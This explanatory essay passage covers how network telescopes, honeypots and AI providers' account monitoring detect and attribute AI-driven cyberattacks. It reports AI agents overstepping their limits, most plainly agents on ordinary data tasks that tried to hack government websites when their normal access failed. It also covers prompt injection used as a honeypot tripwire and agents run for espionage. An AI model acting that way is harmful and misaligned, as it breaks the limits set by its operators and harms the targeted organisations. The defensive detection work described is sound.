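Moore, Shannon and colleagues analysed this kind of random traffic in a technical report on network telescopes. The table shows how long telescopes of different sizes would take to record one infected computer sending ten probes a second.

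| Addresses covered | Share of IPv4 | Average wait | Wait for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million (UCSD originally) | 1 in 256 | 26 seconds | 77 seconds |
| 12.6 million (UCSD now) | 1 in 341 | 34 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| 65,536 | 1 in 65,536 | 1.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 256 | 1 in 16.8 million | 19 days | 58 days |

The UCSD telescope has recorded several worm outbreaks. On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, and researchers could count them because the infected machines sent probes to the telescope. In March 2004 the Witty worm infected about 12,000 computers in 75 minutes. Abhishek Kumar, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver later worked out how Witty chose its random addresses and used the telescope's records to reconstruct which computers had infected which. They traced the outbreak to a single address and found that the attacker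 had targeted machines at a US military base.

Early detection does not always leave time to act. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At that initial rate, one infected computer would become more than 16,000 in two minutes.

CAIDA's *The UCSD Network Telescope* reports that worms, heavy scanning and the side effects of large attacks once made up most of the telescope's traffic. More of it now comes from long, low-intensity events, some connected with botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under one operator's control. Researchers have produced 307 publications from the telescope's data. But hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, considers general background noise less and less valuable, and has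 reconfigured a small group of honeypots to run more deliberate deceptions instead.

A self-spreading AI agent that searched widely for victims would appear in a telescope's records much as a worm does. The closest reported case is in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026), which describes a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models and recruited other agents for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. A worm has to carry its whole program, which for Slammer fitted into 376 bytes. An agent that carried a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would have to copy a terabyte, and few computers could run the model. An agent that hijacks models already in place avoids this problem. A telescope might record that agent's search, but it could not show that an AI was responsible, because a telescope never replies to the sender.

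### Decoys for AI agents

A honeypot does reply to its visitors, so it can reveal more about them. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one built to catch AI agents by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. It imitates a server running a vulnerable version of SSH, a common system for logging in to computers remotely. Palisade deployed it at ten addresses in various countries, gave it domain names that hinted at government defence work, and listed it on search engines that hackers use.

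Nearly all the visitors to such a server are ordinary scripts that run fixed commands. To find an AI among them, Reworr and Volkov used prompt injection, which is planting text meant to give a language model new instructions. They put the text in the welcome message, some files and the output of common commands. To comply, a visitor might have to enter a special command that includes the name of the first US president. A script can't do this, but a person can, so the honeypot also measures how quickly the visitor answers. In trials, Palisade's own agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. If a visitor complies, the honeypot displays a question about the visitor's original instructions.

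The honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential AI agents in about three months. The latest count on the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, is from December 2025 and shows 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents. Palisade calls three of the 14 confirmed because they also answered fast enough.

That is one potential agent in about 1.2 million interactions. Nuclear tests were roughly ten times more common among the IDC's events from 2000 to 2020. The comparison is loose, because one script can produce a huge number of interactions, and a single address accounted for more than 156,000. Some of the potential agents may also be the same attacker, since ten of the 14 detections came from three addresses. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, an account of the project's first months, reported that AI agents made up well below 2.5 per cent of each month's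 attacks.

AI attackers may now be more common than the low count suggests. The honeypot recognises an agent only if the agent obeys the planted text, and *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly train models to resist such text, so Palisade's count could stay low even as AI attacks multiplied. The method can also mistake a person for an agent. In one session the visitor followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspected a person. Palisade calibrated its tests on agents built with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It could repeat those trials with current models to measure how many agents the honeypot now misses, just as the CTBTO checks its laboratories with samples of known radioactivity.

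Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a much larger network of decoys called MadPot, with tens of thousands of sensors. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, describes an agent that attacked a decoy posing as a link between AI models and outside tools. The agent chose a tool that appeared to supply cloud credentials, tested the fake credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions without a syntax error. 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*, adds that the agent tried five ways of moving test data, changing method whenever one failed. Adapting to failure like this is better evidence of an AI than speed alone, since simple scripts are fast too.

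AWS also counted 6.2 million hits on its decoys that imitate AI software in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 689,000 in the first. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, describes these as attempts to attack AI systems. The figures don't measure how many attacks AI systems carried out, and ordinary scripts could have made most of the hits.

### An espionage campaign found in account records

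In September 2025, Anthropic detected the year's most prominent AI-run attack without using a decoy. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used the company's Claude models against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic linked the attackers with high confidence to the Chinese state. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at a handful of important decisions. The AI made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work.

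Anthropic discovered the campaign by examining activity in accounts on its own service. Over about ten days it mapped the operation, banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations. The company was monitoring its users rather than the environment. An AI company can see what a customer asked for and what the model did in response, which is much richer evidence than a stray packet at an unused address. But to find a few attackers, its software also has to check the activity of many honest customers. In that respect the method is closer to Bostrom's Panopticon than to the IMS, although it covers only what people do with one company's products.

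Outsiders also have to take more on trust than they do with the IMS, because only Anthropic holds the records of its accounts. Some security researchers complained that its report contained no technical traces they could look for in their own systems.

### Attacks that never touch a sensor

Telescopes and public honeypots work best against attackers who try large numbers of machines. If the attackers in Anthropic's case had picked 30 addresses at random, the UCSD telescope would have had about an 8 per cent chance of recording a probe. They chose particular organisations, so the actual chance was close to zero. A decoy on the public internet is equally unlikely to attract someone who wants one company's secrets. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge this limitation and add that their honeypot does not cover people who use AI for only part of an attack.

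These sensors would also miss a stolen model, because the copied files can sit on a disk without generating traffic to an unused address or a decoy. The company's own network monitoring might detect a large outgoing transfer. If somebody later runs the model, the heat from the computers will not show which model it is.

An agent that works through a paid account sends requests to the AI provider as other customers do. The provider may recognise misuse, but only on its own service. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* reports on an attacker who automated intrusions with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, confirmed that the attacker had taken data from three targets and run commands on 11 others. Pasquini and colleagues describe a case in which Unit 42 identified DeepSeek's model from logs and configuration files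 that an attacker had accidentally exposed, a mistake investigators cannot count on.

Records kept for other purposes can fill some of the gaps. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the public records of a service that scans web pages for security problems. They found tens of thousands of requests that appeared to come from AI agents using the service to get round restrictions on their internet access. The agents had ordinary tasks, such as finding statistics, but when normal methods failed, they tried to hack three public data providers, including an Australian government health website. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded.

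The strongest evidence of this activity was available from 6 March 2026, but no one reported it until Cable and colleagues published their findings on 23 September, more than six months later. A decoy would have been little help, because the agents were looking for real data on real websites.

### Who was behind the attack

An internet address is much weaker evidence of who is responsible than the site of a nuclear test on land. It identifies a machine, which may belong to a cloud company with customers around the world. The honeypots that hrbrmstr helps to run offered fake AWS credentials that raise an alarm when used. Over six days a single operator took 53 of them, using Google cloud machines in Tokyo, Singapore, Brussels and the United States. The addresses showed that Google owned the machines, but not where the operator was. Palisade's three confirmed agents likewise came from addresses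 in Hong Kong, Poland and Singapore, which are weak evidence of who sent them.

Investigators have better evidence when they can see an attacker's own working files. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a server that Amazon found open to the internet on 10 September. It held the full history of a team of AI agents that had attacked universities in East Asia. Much of the campaign failed. The agents spent 16 hours on one database without success, but they took only about 11 minutes to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a medical-imaging program on another machine. The attacker had written the instructions in Simplified Chinese and set the clock to Chinese time. Amazon used these details and the choice of targets to link the attacker to China with moderate confidence, but the record did not identify a person or an agency.

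Pasquini and colleagues try to identify the attacking software instead. Their decoys make requests that different AI models answer differently, such as asking for a short written explanation of a change to a system. They score each request from 0, when all models answer alike, to 1, when their answers never overlap. The method combined what the agents wrote with any model name they gave, and picked the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. A separate test with four candidates identified the right harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands, in 92 per cent of attempts.

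The results apply to models the researchers had already studied, and thousands of people may use the same model. Investigators who know which model was used can still ask the company behind it for account records, if the attacker used that company's service. Because one answer in ten is wrong, they would want other evidence before accusing anyone.

An AI company's cooperation can confirm whose agents were responsible for an attack when outside evidence is inconclusive. Cable and colleagues used shared targets, tactics and timing to connect two of the three hacking attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

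### The case for more sensors

Defenders reply that sensors can be worthwhile without catching every attack, because revealing a new method sooner gives other potential victims more time to protect themselves. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* reports that its decoy system, MadPot, detected attempts to exploit a Citrix flaw before it was public, and that the investigation led to a skilled group with access to several undisclosed flaws. So decoys can sometimes expose capable attackers as well as careless ones.

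New decoys also produce evidence quickly. According to 林, the median time before an attack on AI software reached a new AWS sensor fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the fastest took 87 seconds. AWS says that a firewall service it sells turns new findings from MadPot into protection for customers within 30 minutes. An agent that needs 13 minutes for an intrusion would be finished with its first victim by then, but a new firewall rule could protect the next ones. Thirty minutes would be too slow against a worm that spreads as fast as Slammer.

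Organisations can detect some targeted attacks by placing decoys inside their own networks. If one machine in 20 is a decoy and an intruder tries 20 machines at random, the chance of touching at least one decoy is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because a careful intruder will not choose at random. The organisation needs no outside permission to install the decoys, and it wants to keep them running, whereas a state suspected of a nuclear test may not want to keep running an IMS station it hosts.

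Sharing a sensor's findings helps organisations other than its owner. Amazon published its account of the university attacks on 20 November 2026. Three days later, the US cybersecurity agency added the medical-imaging flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 26 November to fix it. The agency responded quickly to the report, but by then ten weeks had passed since Amazon found the attacker's server.

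No treaty entitles governments to this kind of data. Amazon and Anthropic choose what to publish about attacks on their systems, and CAIDA gives security researchers access to its telescope data after vetting them. Making all telescope data public would expose the addresses of infected computers, many of which belong to victims who do not know about the infection.
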